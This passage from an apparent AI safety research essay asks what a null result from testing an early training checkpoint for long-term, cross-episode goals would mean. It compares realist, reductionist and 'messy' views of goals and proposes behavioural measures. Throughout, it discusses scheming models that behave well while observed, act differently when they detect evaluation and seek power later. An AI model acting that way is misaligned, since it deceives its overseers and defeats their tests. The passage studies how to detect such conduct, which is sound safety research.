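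Another commenter thought the essay's overall point was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, but that its arguments gave little direct evidence about either. The commenter noted that goals might reduce to a mechanism inside the network rather than to behaviour. Belrose and Pope concede in their footnote that their argument doesn't fully exclude this. The commenter also warned that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning behaviourism, which tried to explain what people do without referring to inner states.

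One author responded that behaviourism has a stronger case in AI, because common training algorithms directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. The algorithms do this, but by changing weights that the model also uses in other situations, so rewarding patience in one game can change choices in another. How far the change spreads depends on how the network is organised. To predict whether an early checkpoint's habits will carry over, researchers need either some knowledge of its internals or a great many observations.

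If the commenter is right about both language models and humans, a model might also change enough during training that reductionism could describe an early checkpoint better, but realism could describe the same model better months later.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith offers a middle position in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report on scheming. In a model with clean goal-directedness, the goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it, so changing the goal would redirect all of that machinery. In a model with messy goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, with no sharp line between goals, beliefs and skills. Carlsmith admits he isn't fully clear on the distinction.

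Brittleness roughly indicates where a system falls. Carlsmith calls a system "sphex-ish", after a wasp known for its rigid routines, if its apparent pursuit of a goal comes from rules that stop promoting the goal when circumstances change a little. He puts people somewhere in the middle, because they can work out how to do a task they have never tried, but they also grab a cookie because they walked past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, but do badly when trading cryptocurrency.

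A system can be robust to some changes and brittle to others. In their grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues found that the model handled changes to the grid that left the task equally difficult, but was sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. Similarly, a checkpoint could handle a new coin value correctly but switch its choice about whether to wait because the prompt contains a picture of a vault.

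How messy a model stays depends partly on its training. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, and he expects local rules to win out when a model is under pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments. Training that starts narrow and becomes more varied might therefore turn a set of separate habits into something closer to one goal.

Scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary good performance. An assistant can earn much of its reward through well-learned habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will lead to power, and it must be ready to stop when the time comes. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to varied conditions in ways that reliably help it win, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to win as part of a long-term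 plan for power. Carlsmith presents this higher standard as an intuition and doesn't press it.

Messiness could also put schemers at a disadvantage. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. If a model's values and skills are mixed together like this, a small change to its weights may not be enough to turn it into a schemer, and a schemer may earn less reward than a model that likes the task.

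A null result on a messy checkpoint therefore has some value, since the checkpoint may be several steps away from scheming. But it doesn't show that further training won't lead to scheming. Carlsmith also points out that messy goals don't rule out seeking power, because people have messy goals and some people still seek power.

### Whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese

A more radical criticism is that researchers can't measure goal-directedness objectively at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that any such measure shows how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it, rather than a property of the system itself. They begin with MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid.

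Rajcic and Søgaard then vary the example. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so nothing distinguishes wandering from searching. If a stone replaces the mouse, its random behaviour is also its best possible behaviour, because it can't move. It behaves just as it would if it craved cheese and were doing all it could to get it. They grant that the existing measure may already deal with the stone, since it is zero for any goal that a system can't affect. They also think that taking ability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help with such cases.

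They see a more serious problem in deciding how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or claim it for later. They ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, and they find it very hard to distinguish a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more. A goal horizon adds such a condition, turning "collect coins" into "collect coins before step 100". One researcher could describe the second version as the same goal with a deadline, and another could describe it as a different goal.

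No set of experiments can rule out every finer description of a goal, but this matters less for a horizon test because a safety case doesn't need a complete description. Developers need to know whether the prospect of coins after step 100 changes what the model does. They can test this by varying that prospect while keeping other conditions fixed, and the result doesn't depend on whether they count one goal or two.

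Another of their examples is closer to the problem of null results. Two mice compete for cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. The mouse that moved away may be bluffing, or it may be bad at following a scent. To find out, the rival has to work out that mouse's reasoning, which includes reasoning about the rival, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Researchers face a similar problem when they test a situationally aware model that may be anticipating their response. They avoid this regress with a naive checkpoint, which is an advantage of early testing even if goal-directedness has no objective measure.

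Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem, because many internal arrangements can produce the same pursuit of cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks only sorted points into groups and did not pursue anything. Researchers who look for a language model's goals also usually study its activity while it works on a task, not its raw weights.

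In one neuroscience study, mice learned to represent how far they had progressed through a task, and didn't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. A checkpoint trained on 100-step games might do the same. It could stop responding to rewards at step 100 because its representation of progress ends there, without having a goal limited to the episode. Training on longer games might then move the cutoff.

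Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. But they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can record features such as persistence without first deciding what goal an agent has.

### One null result on three views

Suppose a checkpoint from early reinforcement learning chooses inconsistently and shows no sign of wanting coins from the next episode. The possible interpretations depend on one's view of goals.

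| View | What the null result could mean | What later training could do |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A long-term goal exists but the model can't act on it, or no goal has formed yet | Add the missing ability, or form a goal |
| Reductionism | The checkpoint has no long-term goal in the situations tested | Add patterns, including long-term ones |
| Messy goal-directedness | No impulse reaches past the episode, or the test missed the contexts where one does | Strengthen, suppress or combine impulses |

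A realist about goals can't rule out that a model has a goal before it has the ability to pursue it. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay imagines a network whose goal is whatever random content its goal slot held at the start of training. Behavioural tests would miss such a goal until the model had learned to act on it. If the slot is still empty, a test that finds no goal is correct for that checkpoint, but the result may not hold for later ones.

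For a reductionist, a checkpoint whose behaviour shows no pattern has no goal, not even a hidden one. But a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested and to situations like those in the test. If researchers draw 300 independent situations at random from some set, and the checkpoint never gives up coins for the next episode, they can be 95% confident that it would do so in less than about 1% of situations in that set.

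Reductionists would predict what comes next from the training data, since Belrose and Pope expect models to reproduce the patterns of goal pursuit it illustrates. Those patterns can conflict, and Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which will become more influential in unfamiliar situations and how they will affect agents over long periods. An early null result doesn't answer either question.

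On the messy view, one checkpoint can have several horizons. It might wait for next-episode coins in 90% of trials framed as investments, 20% framed as unfinished work and 5% framed as a game. The average, 38%, describes none of these settings, and researchers who tested only the game would report a near-null result. If the model later becomes more consistent, it might start waiting in games as it does with investments, or it might stop waiting in investment trials too. Researchers who had tested all three settings could at least see which tendency spread.

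Realism and reductionism about goals differ less in practice than they seem to. Suppose two checkpoints always take the nearer coins, and researchers give both the same training in planning, using only rewards within the episode. Afterwards, one gives up coins in one episode to get more in the next, and the other doesn't. A realist might conclude that the two had different goals all along, while a reductionist would say only that they responded differently to the training. Either way, if the difference wasn't chance, the checkpoints already differed in something that matters for safety, and the early test didn't detect it. Reductionism therefore doesn't answer the objection to early testing, because a reductionist still needs to know what a checkpoint will do once it can plan.

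Researchers could study this without settling whether goals are only patterns in behaviour. They could make several copies of each of the two checkpoints, train every copy to plan within the episode, shuffling the data differently each time, and then offer the copies next-episode coins. If most copies of one checkpoint wait and most copies of the other don't, the difference was already present in the early weights. If the copies of each checkpoint split both ways, later training determines whether a copy waits, and no test of the early checkpoint alone could have predicted the outcome.

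### Counting behaviours without assuming a goal

Reductionism does make an early test easier to carry out. Researchers don't have to fit a discount curve or assume that one goal explains every choice. In each kind of situation, they can measure how much the end of the episode matters:

sensitivity = P(waits for a reward just inside the episode) − P(waits for the same reward just outside it)

If a checkpoint waits 80% of the time inside the episode and 10% outside it, its sensitivity in that situation is 70 percentage points, even if it behaves erratically in other situations. Counting behaviours this way avoids assuming that the checkpoint has a unified goal. It still requires checking that the checkpoint can wait, because a sensitivity of zero is a warning sign only if it can.

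Smith and colleagues mention a similar option in research on deception. Researchers could measure whether a model's behaviour changes as the prompt makes it more obvious that the model is being evaluated, instead of deciding what the model believes or intends. Smith and colleagues think this might be a promising practical approach, although it wouldn't strictly be a deception detector.

They also show why a count shouldn't treat every behaviour alike. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, a learned habit is more likely. A checkpoint that keeps choosing next-episode coins after seeing that they never arrive may likewise have a habit of picking the larger number. Such a habit is still worth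 knowing about, but it is weaker evidence of the flexible planning that scheming requires.

Developers can also act on a list of behaviours. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls a game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin, and points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. The agent learned to go for the coin, even though some odd rule could also have fitted the new examples. Penalising an early checkpoint for accepting next-episode trades might work similarly, whether or not the habit amounts to a goal.

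Early testing was supposed to reveal a goal that the model might later hide. If goals are only patterns in behaviour, the model has no separate goal to hide, and developers could test the finished model instead, since its behaviour is what affects people. Belrose and Pope would also see little reason to look for a hidden goal, because they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

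However, reductionism doesn't exclude scheming by definition, because behaving well under observation and seizing power when an attempt would succeed is also a pattern of behaviour. Dennett's method would attribute a long-term goal to a model if doing so best predicted its behaviour, including in situations nobody had yet tried. Tests of a finished model might never include the situations that expose the pattern, so the original reason for testing earlier checkpoints remains.

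Developers who are unsure which view is right should also consider where most of the risk lies. Suppose, for illustration, that they think models are as likely as not to develop explicit goals that they pursue strategically, and that they put the chance of scheming at 10% if models do and 0.1% if they don't. The overall risk is then about 5%, and 99% of it comes from the case in which models have such goals. In that case, a null result from a checkpoint that can't plan may only mean that the test missed the goal. The reductionist reading makes a null result reassuring mainly in the other case, where the risk was already low, so it can't make up for a failed check on ability.
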